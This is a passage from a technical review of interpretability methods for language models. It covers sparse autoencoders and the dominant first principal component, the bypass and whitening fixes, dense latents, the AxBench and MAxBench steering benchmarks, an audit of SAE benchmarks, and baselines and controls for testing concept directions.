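SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. In the measurements by Delisle and Tan, errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term gives

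FVU outside PC1 ≈ FVU / (1 − *w*)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* is 0.99888 and the FVU is 0.00037, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance. But 0.00037 divided by 0.00112 is 0.33, so the SAE misses a third of everything outside PC1. The ordinary FVU understates this error about 890 times. The table gives the same comparison for nine of the models:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance explained | Variance missed outside PC1 |
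|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 28% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 15% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 22% |

By total variance explained, the Qwen dictionary is the best of the nine. Outside PC1 it is the worst.

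In the running example, a reconstruction that kept only each text's position along PC1 would explain 98% of the variance but discard 91% of the squared length of the sadness direction.

Public dictionaries have the same problem to different degrees. In the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries that Delisle and Tan tested, all for the 1-billion-parameter model, the FVU outside PC1 was typically 2.1 times the total FVU. In the original Gemma Scope, the ratio was between 1.04 and 1.56.

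### Training without PC1 and adding it back

Delisle and Tan propose a repair that they call bypass:

1. Compute the mean **m** and PC1 of the training activations.
2. Subtract the mean from every activation, project out PC1, and train the SAE on what remains.
3. When using the SAE, add the mean and the activation's original PC1 component back to the reconstruction.

Neutral-text cleanup discards the components it projects out of a concept vector, but bypass has to restore PC1 because the network can't predict text well without it. When Delisle and Tan set every activation's position along PC1 to the average, Qwen's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44.

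The table shows the share of latents that have a match in another run. The last column is for a simpler fix, which keeps the ordinary SAE but excludes from the ranking every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more.

| Model | All latents, ordinary SAE | Top 50, ordinary SAE | Top 50, bypass | Top 50, aligned latents left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47% | 5.5% | 73% | 77.5% |
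| Pythia-70M | 47% | 47.5% | 81% | 81.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 49% | 13% | 83% | 87% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 6% | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62% | 4% | 95.5% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 6% | 99.5% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 87% | 93.5% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58% | 92% | 94.5% | 92% |

In the models with the reversal, bypass raised the match rate of the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Removing one component was enough to raise the rate. In a smaller experiment on Pythia-160M, it rose from 4% to 86% after removing PC1, reached 90% after removing two components, and fell to 74% after removing twenty.

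Bypass also frees latents that the SAE would otherwise use to represent PC1. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models. Replacing Qwen's activations with their reconstructions harmed its predictions 44% less than it did without bypass, while the improvement in the other models was at most 11%. Bypass uses one extra number per activation, the position along PC1. When Delisle and Tan compensated by allowing only 63 active latents, Qwen kept 99% of its gain in reconstruction and three other models kept 68–80%.

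A higher match rate doesn't show that the latents are closer to the network's concept directions. A dictionary trained without PC1 lacks the part of each concept that lies along PC1, just as a vector loses the part along any direction removed by neutral-text cleanup. A researcher with labelled texts can estimate the loss before removing PC1 from the cosine between PC1 and the concept's difference-of-means vector.

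### Where bypass makes little difference

Bypass hardly affects how well the latents detect concepts. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on 20 latents, and average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. This is expected, because PC1 contains very little information about these labels. Removing it from the full activations didn't affect classifiers trained on those activations either.

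The match rate for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68% with or without bypass. PC1 therefore explains why the most important latents disagree between runs, but not why so many others do. In the two Gemma 2 models, where PC1 is least dominant, bypass raised the match rate of the top 50 latents by only 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

The reversal depends partly on how one removes a latent. Delisle and Tan tried replacing the values of active latents with other positive values of the same latent, instead of setting them to zero. The top 50 latents in GPT-2 then had a match rate of 83% even without bypass. In Pythia-1.4B, the rate without bypass was still only 27.5%, and bypass raised it to 95.5%.

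Automatically written descriptions of the top 100 latents predicted their activity better after bypass in GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models, but worse in Llama and Gemma 2 2B. In the vision model DINOv2, where PC1 also dominates, bypass reduced the error outside PC1 only from 34.3% to 33.3%, and the match rate across the dictionary fell from 29% to 17%.

The benefit was clearer when changing the model's grammar. The researchers chose five latents from the top 50 and copied their values from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse. An edit succeeded if the model switched between "is" and "are" but did not switch after the same change to a different noun. With the ordinary ranking, no edits succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With bypass, 7%, 38% and 2% succeeded, respectively, and with aligned latents left out, 9%, 32% and 4% did. In Gemma 2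 2B, the success rate was about 64% with every method.

### Simpler ways to handle PC1

Leaving aligned latents out of the ranking takes no retraining and affects only 0.7–3.9% of the active latents. It made the top 50 latents about as reproducible as bypass did. It is the obvious first step when choosing latents from an existing dictionary, but it doesn't improve the reconstruction. In GPT-2, simply ignoring the first token when measuring importance did nearly as well, raising the match rate from 5.5% to 70%.

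Some developers keep the extreme tokens out of training. Lieberum and colleagues excluded start and end tokens when training Gemma Scope. They also divided all activations by one fixed number, which doesn't change PC1's share of the variance. *Qwen-Scope* dropped activations of extreme length, which occurred mostly at first tokens in two of the Qwen3 models.

In tests by Delisle and Tan, excluding first tokens reduced PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B. In Gemma 2 2B, the share fell from 77% to 15% only after they excluded all special tokens.

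Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs with several of these treatments and compared their errors on all tokens, including the extreme ones:

| Training method | GPT-2, total FVU | GPT-2, outside PC1 | Qwen, total FVU | Qwen, outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0043 | 0.137 | 0.00040 | 0.32 |
| Bypass, 63 latents | 0.0043 | 0.134 | 0.00025 | 0.20 |
| Each activation normalized | 0.0044 | 0.138 | 0.00059 | 0.47 |
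| Extreme tokens dropped | 3.5 | 77 | 0.32 | 253 |
| Whitened | 0.0049 | 0.134 | 0.00096 | 0.20 |

An SAE trained without extreme tokens reconstructs them with an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the mean. On ordinary tokens, this kind of SAE did as well as bypass in GPT-2, but in Qwen it did worse than an ordinary SAE. Dropping extreme tokens from training is therefore reasonable only if nobody later applies the dictionary to them.

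Normalizing an activation means subtracting its average entry and scaling the result to length 1. This made reconstruction worse in Qwen and hardly changed it in GPT-2, but it can make the scores look better. For one public GPT-2 dictionary, the FVU outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total FVU in the original space and 1.03 times the total in the normalized space.

Entries that are large on every token don't affect PC1, but they can push a latent's encoder reading so far below zero that the latent never activates. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that autoencoders trained with the same settings had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but over 70% on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. Latents that pointed away from the mean activation were inactive from the start. Delisle and Tan subtract the mean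 before training, which should prevent this.

### Whitening

Whitening, which is also a step in LEACE, rescales activations along every principal component instead of only PC1. It divides each activation's coordinate along a component by the standard deviation of the activations along that component.

The earlier example of two rare concepts 60 degrees apart shows how this can help. Relative to the two principal components, their directions are (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), and the variances along those components are in the ratio 1.5 to 0.5. Dividing each coordinate by the standard deviation along its component gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are at right angles. The encoder can then detect each concept with a dot product, without interference from the other. Undoing the scaling afterwards recovers the original directions. The rescaled directions are exactly perpendicular because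 the concepts are independent, equally common and no more numerous than the dimensions. With more concepts than dimensions, some overlap has to remain.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with two dictionary sizes and several sparsity levels:

| Measure | L1 | L1, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
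|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing accuracy, one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Variance explained | 81% | 77% | 84% | 79% |
| Removing a spurious association | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Changing one class selectively | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Probing improved by about 7% for both types, and variance explained fell by about 5%. The measure in the last row improved by 372% for L1 SAEs, but they started near zero and still scored below unwhitened TopK. Neither of the last two measures changed significantly for TopK. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction gets worse because whitening gives pure-noise directions as much weight as every other direction.

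The gain in probing probably doesn't come from reducing PC1. When Delisle and Tan gave classifiers a single latent, bypass changed accuracy by between −2.6 and +1.8 points, with no consistent improvement. Their own version of whitening reduced Qwen's error outside PC1 by 39%, about as much as bypass (38%), but it raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the ordinary SAE, whereas bypass lowered it. In Gemma 2 2B, whitening slightly increased both errors. Whitening therefore seems most useful for detecting concepts, while bypass is safer when the reconstruction has to go back into the model.

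### Latents that are active on many tokens

Dense latents reflect something in the activations and aren't just a product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, where they define dense latents as those active on more than 10% of tokens. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they deleted the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents, but when they instead deleted the subspace spanned by equally many sparse latents, the dense ones returned.

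Many of these latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. One pair reconstructs most of PC1, with cosines above 0.75. Delisle and Tan likewise found two closely aligned latents in their own dictionary for this model.

But few dense latents are like this pair. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. At layer 25, about 20% of the dense latents raise or lower the probability of next words that begin with a particular letter. Another pair tracks the uncertainty of the model's next-word prediction, and removing its direction changes that uncertainty. Deleting every dense latent would remove all of these, along with any common concept, so leaving only PC1-aligned latents out of a ranking is a much narrower step.

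Some dense latents also suggest that a direction can mean different things in different texts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found pairs of latents in the middle layers that seemed to track the current topic. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering along such pairs often moved the model's continuation towards the topic that the latent had marked in the same text. When a language model compared the continuations with examples from the same text, it found 2–5% of them unclear, but when it compared them with examples from other texts, it found 53–80% unclear. The latents might instead represent something abstract that nobody has managed to describe.

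Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They also warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without matching the network's own directions in it. Because these latents are often active together, many combinations of directions reconstruct the activations equally well, as with the tiles of PC1.

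## Testing whether a direction is the concept

When the true direction is unknown, researchers rely on indirect tests of four kinds:

- Detection: whether scores along the direction identify the concept in new texts, preferably from a new source.
- Selectivity: whether the scores stay low on texts about related concepts.
- Causal effect: whether adding or removing the direction changes the network's output as expected.
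- Agreement: whether other methods, other samples of text and other training runs give the same direction.

In the running example, these tests favour different directions. Suppose a later layer measures sadness with the filter, the best linear detector, and the output depends on that measurement. The last column shows how much the measurement changes when we push an activation one unit along each direction:

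| Direction | Cosine with the concept | Detection (AUROC) | Effect of a unit push |
|---|---|---|---|
| True direction **v** | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Filter | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| PC1 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The filter outperforms the true direction on both detection and causal effect. This is possible because the effect of a push depends on how well it lines up with the weights that later layers use, and those weights needn't point along the displacement. PC1 fails both tests but agrees best between samples. The PC1s from two samples of 100 texts are about a degree apart, whereas a difference of means from 100 texts is typically about 30 degrees off.

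Testing selectivity requires a second concept. Suppose we estimate a sadness direction from sad and neutral texts, but the network represents all unpleasant emotions along it. The direction could separate sad from neutral texts perfectly and still give angry texts the same scores as sad ones, for an AUROC of 0.5 on sad versus angry texts. We would notice this only if the test set contained angry texts.

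### AxBench: the same directions as detectors and as steering vectors

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured detection and steering for the same 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 training responses that expressed it, and the Gemma model under test wrote 72 ordinary responses. The detection test also included hard negatives, which are responses that use a related word in a different sense, so it partly measures selectivity.

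For steering, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept while the researchers added the direction to its activations. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored the other half. The results below are averages over two layers in each model:

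| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on randomly paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

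The linear probe detects concepts as well as the difference of means does but steers worse than PCA. We would expect this if the probe is close to the filter and the difference of means is close to the pattern. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction by training for detection and steering at once.

PCA did badly on both tests. Wu and colleagues ran it only on the positive texts, where the concept hardly varies, so centring the data removes most of the concept's signal. Including the negative texts made no significant difference, presumably because the texts varied more in other ways than in the concept.

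The SAE results partly measure how well the descriptions match their latents. Using labelled texts to choose the latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so many descriptions must have been a poor guide to what their latents detect. However, the latents chosen this way were no better for steering.

A confound in the training data could also have affected every labelled method. One model wrote the positive texts and another wrote the negative ones, so the difference of means includes any difference between the two models' writing. That part should be similar for all 500 concepts and would make each push less effective. Having one model write both groups would show how much this matters.

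Word counts detected concepts nearly as well as the best methods, so a classifier can pass this test without using activations, at least when half the texts are positive. The benefit of using activations became clear when Wu and colleagues added thousands of negatives, so that only about 1% of texts were positive. The difference of means then had an F1 score (which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of positives found) of 0.71–0.79 across the four layers, compared with 0.52–0.56 for word counts and 0.24–0.32 for SAE latents.

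Prompting controlled the output best. This matters when choosing a control method, but it isn't evidence about which direction is closest to the concept.

### Sparse probing and out-of-distribution detection

The main argument for using SAEs as detectors is that they should help when good labels are scarce. If one latent already corresponds to the concept, a classifier only has to find that latent instead of learning thousands of weights.

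*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this argument on 113 classification datasets under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. It compared classifiers trained on a few SAE latents with ordinary classifiers trained on the activations. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a combination of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results.

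According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, SAE classifiers that pooled latents over all tokens seemed to have an advantage over ordinary classifiers until Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary classifiers a learned way to pool tokens too. The earlier comparison was weak because the ordinary classifiers read only the last token, so it mostly measured the value of reading the other tokens.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of prompt absent from training. Ordinary linear probes did very well. Classifiers that used about 20 SAE latents fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. This and parallel work led the team to shift away from fundamental SAE research.

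These tests measure detection, so they don't settle whether the dictionary directions are right. An SAE could contain the exact displacement for harmful intent and still detect it less well than a probe that combines thousands of activation entries to cancel nuisances. The results do undermine the practical case for using an SAE when labels are available. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a companion post to the study of 113 datasets, argues that without measurable gains on useful tasks, it is unclear whether interpretability research is improving our understanding of models.

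### MAxBench: concepts with many values

A concept such as "animal" has many values, and a single direction can't represent both the fact that a text mentions an animal and which animal it is. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, tested ten methods on six concepts of this kind (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years) in four models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The procedure was:

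1. Record activations just before a name appears, for example in a sentence about the country of the Great Pyramid that stops before "Egypt". Leave out some names or whole categories, such as all reptiles.
2. Use each method to find a direction, a subspace or a curve for the concept.
3. Draw random points from the result, and blend them into the activations while the model answers unrelated instructions.
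4. Rate the answers as in AxBench, and add a score for diversity, which is high if the answers mention many different animals from many categories.

Most of the methods return a flat subspace around a centre, and Appapogu and colleagues used the average activation for the concept as that centre. In Gemma 3 1B, the overall scores out of 2 were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Five subspace methods, including PCA and differences between class means | 1.54–1.59 |
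| Random points around the same centre | 1.39 |
| Difference of means, one direction | 1.04 |
| SAE directions | 0.99 |
| Prompting | 0.98 |

PCA is among the best methods in MAxBench, although it was one of the worst in AxBench. Most of the difference comes from how the two benchmarks treat the average activation. PCA subtracts the average activation of the animal texts, which contains the concept "animal", and keeps the variation between animals. AxBench used only this variation, whereas MAxBench added the average back as the centre of the subspace. The subspace methods all did worse when Appapogu and colleagues moved the centre to the origin.

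Some of this advantage may have little to do with the concept. Blending replaces a fraction α of the original activation with the sampled point:

new activation = (1 − α) × (original activation) + α × (sampled point)

The average activation for animals includes the large average shared by all activations, so blending it in keeps the result in the usual range. A point on a line through the origin lacks that shared average, so blending in such a point both adds the concept and shrinks the activation. Centring the single directions on the average of neutral text would separate the two effects. Appapogu and colleagues also tried adding single directions in the ordinary way, but the same few animals kept appearing in the answers.

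In the three larger models, random points around the centre did much worse, so the subspace matters too in those models. Prompting also improved greatly with model size. For days of the week, it scored 1.80–1.87 in the larger models, compared with 1.70–1.84 for the subspace methods. A closed curve through the seven days reached 1.93 in Gemma 3 27B, the best result for that concept, but it didn't beat prompting in Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 3.5 4B. The curve also works only for ordered concepts, so it can't be used for animals or plants.

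The subspaces captured more than the training examples. In Gemma 3 1B, steering with most of them produced dozens of animals that were not in the training set.

### An audit of the SAE benchmarks

Comparisons between SAEs depend on the tests themselves being reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six tests from SAEBench, a widely used suite. Two of them are more complicated than probing or checking descriptions:

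- Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on examples where two attributes always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It then deletes the latents most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents most important for one class, such as one profession, and measures whether the classifier for that class suffers more than those for the other classes.

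Chanin first ran every test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be statistically reliable:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
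| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The 113-dataset version of probing, which follows Kantamneni and colleagues, is about nine times as precise as the five-dataset version. Vafaii and colleagues' iterative SAE leads by 0.015 in one-latent accuracy, which is well above the test's noise by this standard. This threshold doesn't include the additional noise from differences between training runs.

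Chanin next scored SAEs at different points in training. When 500 latents were deleted, scores on both of the complicated tests fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He also trained four similar Matryoshka SAE designs from three random starting points each. On nine of the 34 scores, a different design did best for each starting point. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those measure reconstruction.

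In the last check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with planted directions and compared their benchmark scores with how well they had recovered those directions. For planted concepts common enough for the SAEs to learn, probing scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with recovery, whereas targeted probe perturbation at its standard setting had a correlation of −0.03. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When this test deleted 500 latents, its scores had a correlation of −0.64 with recovery, so SAEs that recovered the directions better tended to score worse.

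Sarawatula and Klindt used both of the failing tests to compare whitened and ordinary SAEs, and their largest reported gain, 372%, came from one of those tests. Their improvement in probing is therefore stronger evidence for whitening than that gain, which is weak evidence.

Even probing can't distinguish good dictionaries from excellent ones. With 16 latents, nearly all the trained SAEs detected single planted concepts with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between their directions and the true ones ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore detect a concept almost perfectly even when its directions are off by about 40 degrees or more.

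### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Peng, Movva and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they come from testing SAEs on the wrong task. To detect or steer a known concept, a researcher has labelled examples or can generate them. Supervised methods have an advantage here because they use those labels directly, while an SAE is trained without them. When the aim is to discover concepts that nobody has named, there are no labels from which to compute a difference of means, but an SAE can still provide thousands of candidates.

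AxBench's 500 concepts came from an SAE's latents, and supervised methods then found better directions for many of them. Wu and colleagues regard SAEs and supervised methods as complementary. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise recommend a supervised probe for a known target and an ordinary activation direction for control. They see SAEs as most useful when a researcher can reuse the dictionary across many questions.

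Latents found through discovery still need testing, because even a convincing description of a latent is only a hypothesis. A researcher can label new texts for the candidate concept and apply the four tests above. An SAE that performs worse than a supervised probe may or may not be useful for discovery, so discovery also needs its own comparisons, for example with independent component analysis or with a language model that reads the texts and proposes concepts.

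A hybrid method uses SAE latents to remove noise from a concept direction computed from labelled texts. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues identify the latents that best separate texts with and without the concept. They reconstruct the activations with those latents emphasised, then compute a difference of means or train a probe on the reconstructions. Steering success rose by 4–16% across six concepts.

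This method chooses which latents to keep, rather than what to remove as neutral-text cleanup does. It can therefore remove a nuisance that never occurs in the neutral texts. But it also loses any part of the concept that the chosen latents miss, and it keeps a nuisance that differs between the two groups, because latents for that nuisance also separate the groups. In the running example, where the sad texts are longer, it could keep a latent for text length.

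### Static word vectors as a baseline for emotion

The word-count result in AxBench raises the question of how much of the information found in activations is already present in the words themselves. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, answered this for several well-known findings by replacing the network's activations with static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. A text's representation is the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order.

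One of the findings was the emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues. Their original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that Qwen2.5 7B had written from the same prompt, together with 98 neutral dialogues. He built the vectors by the same recipe, including the neutral-text cleanup, and tested them on stories about new topics:

| Word vectors | AUROC | Stories assigned to the right emotion |
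|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 42% |
| Word2vec | 0.87 | 48% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 51% |
| Chance | 0.50 | 8% |

The story-writing prompt forbids naming the emotion or using direct synonyms, which should make the vectors reflect the concept instead of the word. But a story about despair still mentions arrests, lost jobs and broken marriages, and those words occur near "desperate" in ordinary text. A vector computed from the emotion's name alone reached an AUROC of 0.75–0.80. On human-written online comments, removing every comment with an emotion word or synonym lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01.

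So emotion vectors can pass a detection test on new topics without any network processing the text. A language model may still store more than vocabulary, but this test can't show whether it does. Barenholtz points out that the baseline doesn't undermine the evidence from steering, or from scenarios in which Sofroniew and colleagues changed a single quantity and kept the wording almost constant. Averaged word vectors would hardly change in those scenarios, so a clear change in an emotion score must come from the model's processing.

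The pain results in the revised version of Tagliabue, Dung and Berg's study show why selectivity is worth testing. In the main test, against matched controls, their pain directions had AUROCs of 0.91–1.00, compared with 0.85–0.88 for static word vectors and 0.73 for keyword counts. Against sentences about intense positive experiences, the static vectors had AUROCs of only 0.66–0.71, while the directions from all 25 language models separated the two groups. The network's contribution is easier to see in this second comparison.

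A direction can also easily look selective because of the baseline used to compute it. The pain direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the fear direction when the researchers computed it by subtracting a control group that included the fear sentences. When they subtracted neutral sentences instead, the cosine rose to 0.58, and the cosine with negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static word vectors. A low cosine between two concept directions is therefore weak evidence of selectivity unless both use the same baseline.

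### Random directions, matched removals and unused pathways

Causal tests need controls because almost any large change to the activations affects the output. The simplest control, used by Khan and colleagues, is to push equally hard along random directions. A concept direction can easily outperform this control because, in 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so pushing along it barely changes the activations along any direction the network uses. Random directions drawn with the covariance of real activations, as in one of the baselines of Korznikov and colleagues, are a stricter control. The direction for an unrelated concept is stricter still, because the network responds to it.

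When a test removes information, the control should remove an equal amount. Barenholtz trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2 7B's activations for their names, and the probes explained 88% of the variance in both. He then removed the part of the activations that static word vectors could predict linearly. This took out at most a third of the activations' variance but lowered the probes' figure to 27–39%. The probes did almost as well as before when he instead removed the same amount of variance along random directions, or when he repeated the procedure with word vectors assigned to the wrong places, so the loss depended on what he removed rather than how much.

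SAE interventions have a further problem, because replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change in the latents to the original activation:

new activation = **a** + (new value − old value) × **d**

where **d** is the latent's dictionary direction. The reconstruction error then stays in the activation, so the edit is the only thing that changes.

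Even a well-controlled edit can work through a route that the network never uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a two-dimensional counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose the first coordinate is +1 or −1 depending on the concept, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is always 0 in normal use, but later layers would respond if it changed. The network's real decision uses other entries, which we leave out. If we take the direction **w** = (0.71, 0.71) and replace the component of (−1, 0) along **w** with that of (1, 0), we get (0, 1), which changes the second coordinate and so affects later layers.

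The output changes because the second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1. The direction **w** also detects the concept perfectly, with scores of +0.71 and −0.71. It passes both tests, but only because the edit moves information from a coordinate that later layers ignore into one that was dormant. Editing the two parts of the direction separately can check for this. Here, changing the first coordinate alone does not affect the output, and the second coordinate never varies with the concept in normal use.

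The opposite error is also possible. If a network represents a concept in several places, deleting one of those representations may have no effect, even though the network normally uses it.

### How extraction settings change the result

Agreement between studies is hard to judge when they record activations differently. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared two ways to record activations for 20 emotions, while the model reads prepared passages about each one and while it writes its own stories. The vectors from writing had lower cosines between emotions in all seven comparisons, for example 0.36 against 0.67 in the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. The average cosine in that model also varied by layer, from 0.96 a quarter of the way through to 0.36 halfway and 0.93 at the end.

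A low average cosine between the vectors is weak evidence that they are right, though Jeong treats it as good separation. Twenty random directions would have an average cosine near zero, lower than that of any procedure he tried. In his steering test, which is better evidence, an independent emotion classifier detected the expected shift in 37 of 40 cases.

A second paper, Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, tested how much the arrangement of the emotions depends on the settings. For each set of vectors, he computed the cosine between every pair of emotions, then calculated the rank correlation between the cosines from two sets. A value of 1 means that both sets order the pairs from most to least similar in the same way. When five model families read the same passages under the same settings, the correlations between their instruction-tuned models were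 0.74–0.92. Changing the procedure within a single model had a much larger effect:

| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight settings of the story-writing procedure | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers in the model | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The eight settings include the prompts, the layer, the token position and the baseline. The second row suggests that two studies could both describe their method as story-based extraction and get unrelated results, though sampling error alone could produce a correlation near zero. One version averaged 50 stories per emotion, while the other apparently used a single prompt and a single story, and a vector from one story mostly reflects that story's plot. Jeong changed all eight settings at once and notes that testing them separately would be the next step. His text and one of his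 figures define the second version differently. The second row isolates the effect of the settings only under the figure's definition, in which both versions use 16-bit numbers.

The effect of numerical precision needs similar caution. Storing a model's weights as 8-bit numbers saves memory but introduces small rounding errors. In this test, each version of the model wrote its own stories, and one different word early in a story can change the rest of it. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of rounding on the activations with the effect of different texts. Giving both versions the same texts would isolate the effect of rounding.

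Prompt wording can affect causal tests just as much. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study of sentiment in Gemma 2 2B in which an SAE-based intervention improved the F1 score by 37 percentage points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

The high agreement Jeong found between model families (0.74–0.92) may come from the passages rather than the models. All the models were given the same passages, and passages about fear and anxiety presumably share more vocabulary than passages about fear and pride. Static word vectors might therefore arrange the 21 emotions in much the same way. Running Barenholtz's baseline on Jeong's passages would show how much of the agreement comes from the texts.
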